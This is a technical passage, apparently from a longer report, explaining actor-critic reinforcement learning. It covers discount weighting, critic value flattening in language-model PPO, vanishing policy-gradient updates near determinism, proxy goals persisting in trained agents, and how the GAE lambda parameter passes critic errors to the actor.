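Omitting γᵗ has milder consequences when states do not share parameters. Wang and colleagues proved that if the actor has a separate parameter for each action in each state, the update without γᵗ still converges to the optimal return, provided episodes can start in any state. The weights then affect only the speed of learning. For more general policies, they showed that the difference between the two update directions, after rescaling, shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1. Nota and Thomas's second example depends on one parameter serving every state,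 an extreme form of the sharing that occurs in any neural network.

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. This fits how researchers usually evaluate agents by total reward per episode.

In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) investigated why the omission often helps. They ran PPO on simulated robots in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They proposed that later states help the network learn useful features, and that the exact weighting nearly prevents this by giving those states almost no weight. To test this, they turned the difference between the two updates into an additional task that could affect learning only through the features, and they report that the results support their explanation. The exact weighting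 did better in environments they built so that the reward changed sign after a certain step, which made later states a poor guide to earlier ones.

The critic's discount factor also appeared to affect its predictions for states outside its training data. Zhang and colleagues reset the simulator to try extra actions from the same state, then averaged the critic's estimates for the resulting states into its target. The extra samples should reduce noise, and they did roughly no harm with γ = 0.99, but they significantly lowered performance in four of six tasks with γ = 1. Because the critic had not trained on the extra states, Zhang and colleagues infer that it generalized worse when it had to predict undiscounted returns.

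### Value flattening in language models

When PPO trains a language model, the critic's loss usually applies at every token of a response, although a few steps may decide whether the answer is correct. This resembles the long corridor with one junction. Li and colleagues found that the critic's outputs were nearly constant in this setting, which they call value flattening.

The table uses the paper's method to split the critic's loss into a mean-fit term and a variance penalty for an episode in which the lamp is off and the agent collects the reward of 1.

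| Critic's output | Mean-fit term | Variance penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in all ten states | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 in the corridor, 1 at the junction | 0.2025 | 0.0225 | 0.225 |

The second critic is exactly right, but the variance penalty offsets nearly half of its improvement in the mean-fit term. The remaining advantage is small, and noise can easily hide it when data are limited.

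Li and colleagues also found flattening in FrozenLake, a grid maze where the return is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so a cell's value is the probability of reaching the goal from that cell. The flattening was worse in larger mazes, but larger mazes are also harder to explore and probably give the critic less experience of each cell, so the test does not isolate the variance penalty as the cause.

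Their fix was to supervise the critic only at the points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, with a fourth at 95% in very long ones. The critic still produced a value at every token, and the actor's loss and the method for computing targets stayed the same. The error cuts of 36%, 11% and 21% mentioned earlier were at the 30%, 60% and 90% points, respectively. The actor also improved. The table gives the average accuracy on mathematics problems for the smaller of their two models.

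| Where the critic's loss applies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every token (standard PPO) | 37.60% |
| Three random positions | 36.59% |
| 20%, 50% and 80% | 44.65% |
| 30%, 60% and 90% | 45.57% |

Three random positions limit the variance penalty to three predictions, as three fixed ones do, but they did no better than standard PPO, so a smaller variance penalty is not enough to explain the gain. The other cause Li and colleagues proposed, similar updates from neighboring tokens, would explain why spreading out the positions matters. Covering the end of the response also mattered. Without the extra point at 95%, accuracy was 44.10%, and the rate of repetitive text was 18.33% instead of 1.12%. With 16 or 64 positions, training rewards fell back toward those of standard PPO, though results varied noticeably between runs. For the larger model, the fix raised average accuracy only from 48.50% to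 50.51%.

These experiments are good evidence that the choice of training states alone can change what a critic learns, since the reward and the form of the targets stayed the same. The size of the effect is less certain. Li and colleagues measured the error after subtracting each response's average, at the positions where they had trained the sparse critic. They also compared each critic with the values of its own policy, and the policies had diverged by then, so part of the difference in error may come from the policies.

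A comparison with a fixed policy suggests that much of the problem remains. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a critic correctly predicted whether the chance of success would rise or fall between two points in a response. A standard PPO critic was right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, no better than guessing. *VinePPO* found that a PPO critic barely beat chance at ranking candidate next steps.

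Wang, Li and colleagues then changed how the critic produces its values. Each output adds to a running total that determines the predicted chance of success. Training on an error late in a response therefore also corrects the contributions from earlier positions. With a fixed policy and the same loss, the new critic predicted the direction of change correctly only 52.71% of the time, against 50.70% for a standard critic, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

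### Choosing the critic's data for the actor's sake

Some researchers have designed the critic's training around the actor because of the weighting problem. Vaswani, Babanezhad and Kazemi (2023) argue in *Decision-Aware Actor-Critic with Function Approximation and Theoretical Guarantees* that minimizing the critic's TD error may be only weakly related to earning high reward. They instead derive a joint objective for both networks, and prove that their critic objective does better than squared error on simple choice problems.

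In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) found that some prompts, the questions given to a language model, could dominate the critic's updates in a finite batch because their returns were highly variable. They reweighted the prompts by dividing each one's critic loss by the standard deviation of its sampled returns.

Zhou and colleagues also found a case where the two networks should train on different responses. Developers sometimes discard responses that hit the length limit before finishing. Discarding these responses for both networks makes training optimize the reward among finished responses, and the share of unfinished ones can grow. Zhou and colleagues discard them only for the actor. Suppose that at some point in a response, half of the possible continuations hit the limit and earn 0, while the other half finish with a correct answer and earn 1. A critic trained only on finished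 responses outputs 1 at that point, so finishing gets an advantage estimate of 0. A critic trained on all responses outputs 0.5, so finishing gets +0.5. The proof that a baseline cancels out of the expected gradient does not apply here, because the filter keeps or discards an action based on what happened after it.

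## Why learning stops when a policy becomes nearly deterministic

The actor's expected update in a state depends partly on the probability of each action, so it shrinks toward zero as the policy settles on one action, even if that action is the wrong one. The critic's update does not contain this probability factor.

### The expected update for two actions

Suppose that a policy chooses between right and left using stored preferences, as in the earlier two-action example. This is called a softmax policy. Let p be the probability of going right. The score function for right's preference is 1 − p if the agent goes right and −p if it goes left. Averaging over the two actions gives the expected update to that preference:

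p·(1 − p)·Q(right) − (1 − p)·p·Q(left) = p(1 − p)·(Q(right) − Q(left))

Left's preference changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The table shows the update when right is worth 1 and left is worth 0.

| p | V | Advantage of right | Advantage of left | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.0099 |

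V is the average value of the policy's actions, weighted by their probabilities, so it approaches the value of the action that the policy nearly always takes. That action's advantage is (1 − p) times the difference in value between the two actions, where p is the probability of taking it, so the advantage tends to zero as p approaches 1. The other action, left, keeps a large negative advantage, but the agent rarely takes it, so this advantage rarely enters an update.

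The formula gives the same result for p = 0.01 as for p = 0.99, so a policy that is nearly certain of the wrong action gets an expected correction of only 0.0099.

The critic's expected correction is the gap between its average target and its output. If the output is 0.2 too low, the gap is 0.2 whether p is 0.5 or 0.99. A settled policy also makes the critic's task easier, because the targets vary less and stop changing once the policy does. With returns of 1 and 0, the variance of the targets is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99. The critic stops learning only when its predictions match its targets. In the corridor, an actor that always moves right has stopped learning, but its critic may still be far from the correct values.

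### How slowly the last errors disappear

In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that a softmax policy converges to the best policy if it stores a separate preference for every action in every state, each update follows the exact gradient rather than a sampled estimate, and episodes can start in any state. Under these conditions, the policy's shortfall in return after t updates shrinks in proportion to 1/t. They also proved that the shortfall cannot shrink faster without an entropy bonus.

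In the two-action example, with its step size of 0.4, a policy that starts at p = 0.5 needs about 16 updates to reach 0.9, about 134 to reach 0.99 and about 1,260 to reach 0.999. Once the policy is mostly right, each tenfold reduction in its remaining error takes roughly ten times as many updates as the previous one.

The constant in front of 1/t depends on the best action's lowest probability during training. Mei and colleagues showed this with three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and two similar starting policies. The last two columns, calculated from their formula, give the first update to each action's preference before it is multiplied by the step size.

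| Starting probabilities | Update for the best action | Update for the second-best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.01, 0.94 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| 0.01, 0.05, 0.94 | 0.009 | 0.038 |

From the first start, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. From the second, it took more than 7,000 updates to move away from a suboptimal action. At the second start, the best and second-best actions both have large advantages, but the second-best is five times as probable, so its update is more than four times as large. Once the policy takes the second-best action nearly every time, V is close to 0.9 and the best action's advantage is down to 0.1. If the best action's probability is still 0.01, its expected update is only 0.001.

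*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this pull toward suboptimal actions a gravity well. It can be far more severe in long tasks. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed tasks in which the number of updates needed to converge is at least the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), even with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy. These are worst cases, and they do not show how often ordinary tasks behave this way.

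### From a confident policy to a persistent proxy

In the three-action example, a good action keeps the policy from finding a better one. A similar argument about features would explain why actors keep relying on proxies. Whichever feature first produces near-optimal behavior makes the policy nearly deterministic in the training states. The actor's updates there become tiny, including those that would have strengthened a feature more closely tied to the reward. If the first feature is a proxy, the actor keeps relying on it while the critic, whose updates have not shrunk, keeps refining its predictions.

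The policy from the earlier example, which steps right with a probability that increases with

w₁·(wall signal) + w₂·(coin signal)

shows how this could work. Suppose that the network represents the wall from the start, with a signal of 1, but develops a coin signal only after p has reached 0.99. By then w₁ is about 4.6 and w₂ is 0. The coin signal is strong, at 3 when the coin is on the right and −3 when it is on the left. From then on, with a step size of 1 and a difference in value of 1, each update adds p(1 − p) to w₁ and three times that to w₂. The agent would go left toward a displaced coin once 3·w₂ exceeded w₁. If the updates had stayed at their original size of 0.25, this would take three updates. Because they shrink, it takes about 3,100. If the coin signal had been available from the beginning, the agent would have followed the coin all along.

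If the coin signal were only as strong as the wall signal, both weights would grow by the same amount, and w₁ would stay 4.6 ahead. The agent would ignore a displaced coin 99% of the time however long training lasted. Because every training level gives both features the same credit, larger updates would also leave the difference unchanged.

The argument therefore rests on several assumptions:

- The proxy and the reward prescribe the same actions in nearly all the training data.
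- The network learns the proxy first, or represents it more strongly.
- Nothing restores the actor's updates. Entropy bonuses and advantage normalization, which a later section covers, both counteract the effect.
- The critic still has errors that a feature closer to the reward would reduce.

The last assumption is the weakest. The critic that uses the distance to the wall has no error left in the training corridor, so further training there would not teach it about the coin. The argument explains why an actor would stop changing before its critic does, but not why the critic's later changes would move it closer to the reward.

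### Sampling noise

Mei and colleagues used exact gradients, but a real agent estimates its updates from sampled actions. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that the noise in the softmax update also shrinks to nearly nothing when the policy is close to deterministic, so random errors may do little to change the policy. The score function for the favored action is 1 − p, which scales down any error in that action's advantage estimate along with the advantage itself.

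The remaining noise comes from rare, large updates. Suppose that the policy takes the worse of two actions 99% of the time, the actions have values of 0 and 1, and the critic is accurate. Each time the agent takes the worse action, the update lowers its preference for that action by 0.0001. When it takes the better action, the update lowers the same preference by 0.98. The average decrease is still 0.0099, but nearly all of it comes from the 1% of samples in which the agent takes the better action.

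Whether the agent recovers depends on how often it still tries the better action. In the CoinRun experiments, each worker recorded 16,384 steps per cycle. If a situation accounts for 1% of those steps and the better action has a probability of 0.01, a worker samples that action there once or twice per cycle. At a probability of 0.0001, it does so about once every 61 cycles.

Exploration can correct a wrong action in this way, but it does not help separate two features that lead to the same action, as the coin and the wall do in the training corridor.

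### Rare levels where the proxy fails

Training data might contain a few levels in which the proxy and the reward disagree. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied this case in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), using a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the proxy can do badly on the true goal in that level.

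Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most α. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it can end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with the policy that pursues the proxy. They prove that this policy can fall well short of the best return in deployment if most levels there are distinguishing. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is, because it doesn't model which policies networks tend to learn.

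The factor p(1 − p) further reduces the contribution of rare levels to the expected update. Suppose that 1% of levels are distinguishing, and that each has one decisive state, where the difference in value is 1. For an untrained policy with p = 0.5, these levels contribute 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. Once the policy follows the proxy 99% of the time in them, they contribute about 0.0001, or 1/25 as much.

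But the updates from ordinary levels shrink too. If the policy reaches p = 0.9999 in the ordinary levels while it is still 99% wrong in the distinguishing ones, each group contributes about 0.0001. After that, the distinguishing levels provide most of the actor's signal, although they make up only 1% of the data. Rare disagreements can therefore determine what the policy eventually learns, and the vanishing updates mostly affect how long this takes. In CoinRun, moving the coin in only 2% of training levels noticeably changed the agent's behavior, as a later section describes.

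In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an actor that abandoned a proxy. The goal was in the top-left corner of a grid in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. The policy first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed deterministically for the top-left region, passing through the goal if possible. Finally, it learned to go directly to the goal. Its determinism in the second stage did not prevent it from reaching the third, at least when the goal was often away from the corner.

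Their theory explains the sequence without vanishing advantages. It describes an idealized learner that trades off a policy's regret (how far its return falls short of the best possible) against a measure of the policy's complexity. The learner gives regret more weight as it gains experience, so it starts with simple, high-regret policies and later switches to complex, low-regret ones. Under this theory too, rarer disagreements should delay the switch, because ignoring them adds less regret. A long delay therefore doesn't distinguish this explanation from vanishing advantages.

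As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels in which the current policy has high regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the procedure keeps generating levels with the cheese away from the corner. This makes the informative states more frequent, which offsets a small p(1 − p). They prove that any policy within ε of the best under this regret-based objective is also within ε of the best in deployment, as long as the possible training levels include the deployment levels and the reward is reliable there. In their grid-world experiments, current methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but still misgeneralized in some cases.

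### Drift in the weights

The actor's weights can keep changing even when its updates are small. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that a softmax policy becomes fully deterministic only as its parameters go to infinity. In the two-action example, the gap between the preferences keeps growing, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates. This growth strengthens the features that the policy already uses, so it does not make the policy rely less on a proxy.

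Shared parameters are a more likely source of change. In a coupled agent, the critic's loss keeps altering features that the actor depends on, with no factor of p(1 − p) to slow it down. If this lowers the probability of the correct action in a training state from 0.99 to 0.9, the actor's expected update there grows about ninefold and pushes the probability back up. The actor gets no such correction in situations that never occur in training. Its behavior in the test corridor could therefore drift while its training behavior stays the same, but there is no reason to expect drift toward the coin.

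Shared parameters can also slow learning. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) found in *Ray Interference* that when an agent approximates its policy with shared parameters and generates its own training data, it can learn one thing at a time, with a plateau in performance before each new step, even when learning several things in parallel would be better.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace slow escape from a nearly deterministic policy partly to actions with negative advantages, which reinforce the favored action whenever the agent samples them. Their method scales each term of the update using the product of the action's advantage and its surprisal, which measures how improbable the action was. For a policy with one state, they prove that a limiting version of the method escapes in a time that grows only logarithmically with the initial imbalance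 between the action probabilities. They also construct an exact example with shared parameters in which the mechanism fails, so a fix proved for policies with a separate preference for each action may not work in a neural network.

### Goals that persist from earlier training

The most relevant experiments come from Brown and Young, who trained 108 maze agents. They first trained 12 agents to reach one object each, such as a red cross, in randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes. They then trained copies of each agent to reach a second object, which produced the other 96. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and -0.1 for every other step. The test, described earlier, measured which of two objects each agent reached first.

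Goals learned early persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Early goals also inhibited the learning of later ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, while its preference for red grew stronger. Across all two-stage agents, features that the two goals shared gained value, and new features in the second goal gained less than they would have without the first stage.

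The argument about vanishing advantages predicts this pattern. If the agent already approaches red objects, it reaches the red cross from the start of the second stage, so little signal remains to teach it about shape. The training curves are consistent with this. Average reward often dropped when the goal changed, but sometimes it did not, because the new goal contained a feature the agent already pursued.

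The roughly 90% accuracy reported earlier measures how well some of an agent's choices predict its other choices. To predict preferences from the training history alone, Brown and Young built a model that simulates how much an agent comes to value each color and shape during training. They fitted one set of 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

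| Training history given to the model | Prediction error | Directional accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages, in order | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| Both stages, order ignored | 0.153 | 87.1% |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 77.3% |

Accuracy for the first row fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young removed the possibility of reaching neither object and scored only the choice between the two. The first stage therefore clearly matters, but its order relative to the second stage matters much less. If the first successful feature blocked later ones, we would expect order to have a larger effect, though Brown and Young suggest that their model may not fully capture that effect.

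The model's update contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent pursues its goal, multiplied by a term from an entropy bonus. Learning in the model stops when the entropy term reaches zero, which happens at a p of about 0.81 for the fitted parameters. Since p(1 − p) is still 0.16 at that point, it is not what stops learning. Features learned earlier inhibit new ones because they have already brought the goal's total value to its stopping level. This resembles the argument about proxies, since behavior that is already good enough leaves little reason to learn anything else, but the mechanism differs.

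Brown and Young relate their findings to plasticity loss, in which networks become less able to learn from new data as training goes on, and gradient starvation, in which features that are easy to learn dominate the updates and suppress the learning of others. They did not isolate vanishing advantages as the cause, and plasticity loss could also explain why the second goal's new features gained less value. An experiment could separate these explanations by making the actor's choices more random at the start of the second stage without changing its features. If vanishing advantages were responsible, the new features should then gain more value. The agents all used the same algorithm and network design, with one random seed each, so it is unclear how far the results extend to other settings.

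## How the GAE parameter lambda passes critic errors to the actor

One factor in the actor's update comes from its own action probabilities, which can make the update vanish. The other factor, the advantage estimate, comes partly from the critic, and the GAE parameter lambda controls how much of the critic's error reaches the actor.

### The estimator

An agent can estimate an action's advantage by adding up the rewards of the next few steps, using the critic's estimate for everything after that, and subtracting the critic's estimate for the starting state. With one and two observed rewards, the estimates are:

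one step: r₀ + γ·V(s₁) − V(s₀)

two steps: r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·V(s₂) − V(s₀)

An estimate with few observed rewards depends heavily on the critic. An estimate with many is noisy, because each reward depends on chance and on the agent's later actions. GAE averages all of them with the same weights as the lambda-return. The k-step estimate equals the sum of the first k TD errors, each discounted by γ per step, because the critic's outputs for the states in between cancel. The average therefore simplifies to

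GAE = δ₀ + γλ·δ₁ + (γλ)²·δ₂ + …

Earlier researchers had proposed the GAE formula, and in 2015 Schulman and colleagues proved that with λ = 1 it gives the correct expected update for any critic. With λ below 1, this holds in general only if the critic is correct.

### How a critic error enters the estimate

Let e(s) be the critic's error in state s, meaning its output minus the true value under the current policy. The error changes each TD error by γ·e(s′) − e(s). Adding these changes with GAE's weights gives

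−e(s₀) + γ·e(s₁) − γλ·e(s₁) + γ²λ·e(s₂) − (γλ)²·e(s₂) + …

and collecting the terms for each state gives

change in the estimate = −e(s₀) + γ(1 − λ)·[e(s₁) + γλ·e(s₂) + (γλ)²·e(s₃) + …]

The critic's error in the current state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it acts as a baseline and drops out of the expected update. Its errors in later states depend on where the action leads, so they can bias the update.

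In the first corridor example, a new critic that output 0 everywhere gave the mistaken step left from cell 3 an advantage estimate of 0.625, although the true advantage is −0.171. The critic's output for cell 3 is 0.9 too low, which adds 0.9 to the estimate. Its outputs for the next three states, cells 2, 3 and 4, are too low by 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which subtracts 0.045 × (0.81 + 0.855 × 0.9 + 0.731 × 1) = 0.104. The estimate is therefore −0.171 + 0.9 − 0.104 = 0.625.

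A step right from cell 3 also gains 0.9 but loses only 0.045, so its estimate is 0.855. The estimated gap between right and left is 0.23, compared with a true gap of 0.171. On average, the actor would still learn to step right. The positive estimate for the mistaken step left came almost entirely from the baseline error.

If the error is the same in every later state and the episode is long, these errors have a total weight of γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ). This is the factor κ from the bound on the critic's own targets, because GAE and the lambda-return use the critic's estimates in the same way.

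| λ | Total weight, γ = 0.99 | Total weight, γ = 0.999 | Weight of the next state alone, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.050 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total weight falls slowly as λ rises and is still about one half when λ equals γ. A typical λ of 0.95 therefore barely reduces the effect of an error that persists over many states, but it greatly reduces the effect of an error in a single state because it spreads the weight over many steps.

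The zeros in the last row assume that the recording continues until the episode ends. Otherwise, the critic's estimate for the last recorded state enters the advantage estimates at every value of λ. With γ = 0.999 and the 256 recorded steps of the CoinRun experiments, an error in that estimate affects the first recorded step's advantage with a weight of 0.77 at λ = 1.

The current-state error cancels only if the critic's output for a state does not depend on what happened after the agent acted there. Schulman and colleagues therefore updated the policy before the critic in each cycle. If they had fitted the critic to the new data first, its predictions could have reflected the outcomes of the actions it was about to help score. In the extreme case, a critic that fitted the batch perfectly would make every TD error zero, and the actor would learn nothing.

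### Which errors change the actor's choices

If the critic's outputs are 0.3 too high everywhere and no action can end the episode, the bias in the advantage estimate is the same for every action, so it cancels out of the expected update.

A constant critic error matters when some actions end the episode, because the critic has no error after the episode ends. In cell 4 of the corridor, stepping right reaches the coin and ends the episode, while stepping left continues it. Suppose the critic is 0.3 too high in every cell and the policy steps right almost every time. The table gives the estimated advantage of stepping right minus that of stepping left. The true difference is 0.19.

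| λ | Right minus left in cell 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.165 |
| 1 | 0.19 |

With λ = 0, the actor learns to avoid the coin because the critic overestimates the value of continuing. If the critic instead underestimates that value everywhere, ending the episode looks better than it is, even without a reward. A constant per-step bonus changed the best policy in the corridor for the same reason.

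Raising lambda also reduces the effect of irregular critic errors, which can hide a small action gap. In the corridor with 1,000 cells and γ = 0.999, the gap is between 0.0007 and 0.002. If the critic's errors are independent from cell to cell, with a typical size of 0.01, they distort the estimated gap by about 0.014 at λ = 0, seven times the largest true gap. At λ = 0.95, the distortion is about 0.0007, because each state's error counts for only about a twentieth as much. A critic that is useless to the actor at λ = 0 can therefore be useful at 0.95, at least near the coin, where the gap is largest.

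### Climbing the critic or following the reward

With λ = 0, the advantage estimate is r₀ + γ·V(s₁) − V(s₀). In a task where the only reward comes at the end, r₀ is 0 at almost every step. At those steps, the actor learns to prefer whichever action leads to the state with the highest critic output.

With λ = 1, the advantage estimate is the observed return minus the critic's output for the current state. The critic affects only the noise in the updates and, through that noise, which actions the policy converges to. The expected update is correct even if the critic is wrong in every state, so nothing in the actor's training rule keeps the two networks consistent.

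When λ is between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives k steps after an action has a weight of γᵏ in the return, but GAE gives the observed reward a weight of (γλ)ᵏ. The actor therefore receives a share λᵏ of the credit directly and the rest only through the critic's estimates.

| λ | Reward 10 steps later | Reward 50 steps later | Reward 100 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
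| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With λ = 0.95, an action taken 100 steps before the coin gets less than 1% of its credit directly from the coin. The rest comes through the critic's estimates, which causes no problem if the critic has learned the correct values.

Schulman and colleagues explain this in terms of reward shaping. A TD error is the reward after shaping with the critic's output as the potential, so GAE is a sum of shaped rewards with the steeper discount γλ. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this discount gives little weight to anything more than about 17 steps later, compared with about 100 steps for γ alone. Shaping with the true values puts an action's whole effect in the step where the agent takes it, so the steeper discount removes only noise. If the critic is wrong, some of the action's effect remains in later steps, and the steeper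 discount removes part of it.

The test corridor shows how critic errors can reach the actor. The coin is in cell 1, but the critic bases its values on the distance to the wall, giving 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in cells 2 to 4 and 1.11 at the wall. The table gives the advantage of stepping left minus that of stepping right when training resumes in this corridor with a policy that still moves right almost every time.

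| Cell | True difference | Estimate, λ = 0 | Estimate, λ = 0.95 | Estimate, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.171 | −0.020 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.014 | 0 |

With λ = 0, the critic's errors push the actor toward the wall in cells 3 and 4, although the true difference there is 0 because, after a single step left, the policy would turn around and walk right. In cell 2, the errors also reduce the signal for taking the coin to about a fifth of its true size. With λ = 1, the wall has no such effect. The bias at λ = 0 lasts until the critic corrects its estimates, which takes longer if the critic's own targets also use a low λ.

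In the original corridor, this critic and the one that uses the distance to the coin both predict returns without error, so they give the actor identical estimates at every λ. An actor can learn a proxy from the critic only if the proxy predicts returns badly in some states the agent visits during training.

Even at λ = 0, the critic shapes the actor's behavior only in the training states. An actor can learn to always move right from a critic that uses the distance to the coin, because moving right always raises that critic's output in training. In the test corridor, the same critic's output falls toward the wall, so an actor that always moves right moves toward lower values. The actor learned from the advantage estimates which action to take in each training state, but not which feature of the state made that action good. A low λ makes the actor depend more on the critic during training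 but does not make the two generalize in the same way.

### What experiments show about lambda

Schulman and colleagues trained agents with trust region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO that limits how much each update can change the policy. The best values of λ were between 0.92 and 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart (averaged over 21 runs) and between 0.96 and 0.99 for teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk (averaged over nine runs). When the robot had to stand up from the floor, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well. They report that λ = 0 led to excessive bias and poor performance, which fits the arithmetic for irregular errors. The best λ was usually well below the best γ. They attribute this to λ introducing much less bias than γ when the critic is reasonably accurate, because a lower γ changes the expected update no matter how good the critic is.

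The actor's estimates and the critic's targets can use different values of λ, although the common way of computing the targets makes them equal. Aitchison and Sweetser (2022), in *DNA*, argued that the actor and critic need different settings. On three Atari games, they measured the noise in each network's gradient relative to the gradient's size. At the end of training, the actor's gradient was 12.6 times as noisy as the critic's by this measure. They therefore expected the actor to benefit from low-noise estimates and the critic from low-bias ones.

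They tested this with separate networks and found that a λ of 0.8 for the actor and 0.95 for the critic worked better than using either value for both. On a benchmark of five other Atari games, setting both to 0.95 lowered the score from 252 to 191. Raising the actor's λ made its gradient noisier, as expected, but they were surprised that raising the critic's λ made the critic's gradient less noisy.

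In this experiment, where γ was 0.999, lowering the actor's λ from 0.95 to 0.8 only raises the total weight of later-state errors from 0.98 to 0.995. But it raises the weight of the next state's error from 0.05 to 0.2, and the share of credit that comes directly from a reward 10 steps later falls from 60% to 11%. The agents did better even though the actor depended more on the critic, so the critic's short-range estimates must have been accurate enough for the reduction in noise to outweigh the added bias.

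The result does not hold in every setting. The same split made PPO with a single shared network perform worse, and an actor λ of 0.8 did poorly on simulated robots, where Aitchison and Sweetser went back to 0.95. They measured scores and gradient noise, so the experiment does not show which features the actors learned to rely on.

The coefficient from the derivation also appears in a convergence theorem for PPO by Su and colleagues. The theorem bounds two quantities together: how far the actor is from a point where the gradient of the return is zero, and how far the critic lags behind the changing policy. Critic errors enter the actor's bound through

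γ(1 − λ)·[1 + γλ + (γλ)² + …]

with one term for each later state in an episode that could carry an error. For long episodes, this is the total weight in the first table.

The theorem combines this coefficient with the step sizes into a measure of how strongly the networks' errors feed back into each other. The measure grows with the squares of the coefficient and of the ratio between the actor's step size and the critic's. The bound holds only if the measure is below 1, and it weakens as the measure approaches 1. With a lower λ, the critic may therefore have to learn faster relative to the actor for the bound to hold. At λ = 1 the measure is zero, so the actor's bound no longer depends on how quickly the critic learns.

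The assumptions are strong. Besides a critic that can represent the true values exactly, the theorem requires that

- the critic trains on full returns instead of bootstrapped targets
- the critic's value at the end of each episode is correct
- the program does not normalize the advantage estimates
- every relevant action keeps at least some minimum probability

The last condition rules out policies that become arbitrarily close to deterministic, and the bound weakens as the minimum shrinks. The theorem gives upper limits on error, so training can still succeed when its conditions are violated.

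In a two-step task, Su and colleagues found that the bias from critic errors disappeared at λ = 1, as the derivation predicts, while errors from the finite batch and from clipping remained. In an eight-step task with 64 updates per batch, the part of the actor's update that came from critic error and clipping acting together was about five times as large with a slowly learning critic as with a fast one. Clipping depends on the sign of the advantage estimate, so a critic error can change which updates clipping blocks.

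### Critics outside their training data

When the policy first reaches a new kind of state, the critic has not yet trained on it, and the critic's errors there can affect the actor immediately. How well the critic generalizes can therefore matter during training, not only when the agent is tested in a new environment.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies this in language models that solve mathematics problems. It compares a standard critic, which reads a partial solution and outputs a number in one pass, with a generative critic, which writes out its reasoning and then scores the chance of success from 0 to 10. Both learned to predict the success rate of a fixed policy on one set of problems. The paper then measures their mean squared error on other sets, using sampled continuations to estimate the true values.

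| Problems | Error of the generative critic | Error of the standard critic | How much lower the generative critic's error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (same source as the training problems) | 0.053 | 0.067 | 20% |
| Math500 (easier mathematics) | 0.080 | 0.131 | 39% |
| AIME24 (harder mathematics) | 0.025 | 0.052 | 52% |
| GPQA (general science) | 0.030 | 0.058 | 49% |

The generative critic outperformed the other critic by more on unfamiliar problems. The errors are hard to compare between rows. Both critics had lower errors on AIME24, a hard competition, than on their training distribution, probably because the policy rarely solves AIME24 problems, so a low prediction is nearly always right.

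The critics differed in more than whether they reasoned first. The generative critic learned from example reasoning written by GPT-5, and its prompt included the policy's average success rate. Removing information about the policy from the prompt raised the generative critic's error from 0.051 to 0.058. That increase is about half the gap between the two critics on the training distribution, so this information could account for much of the generative critic's advantage there.

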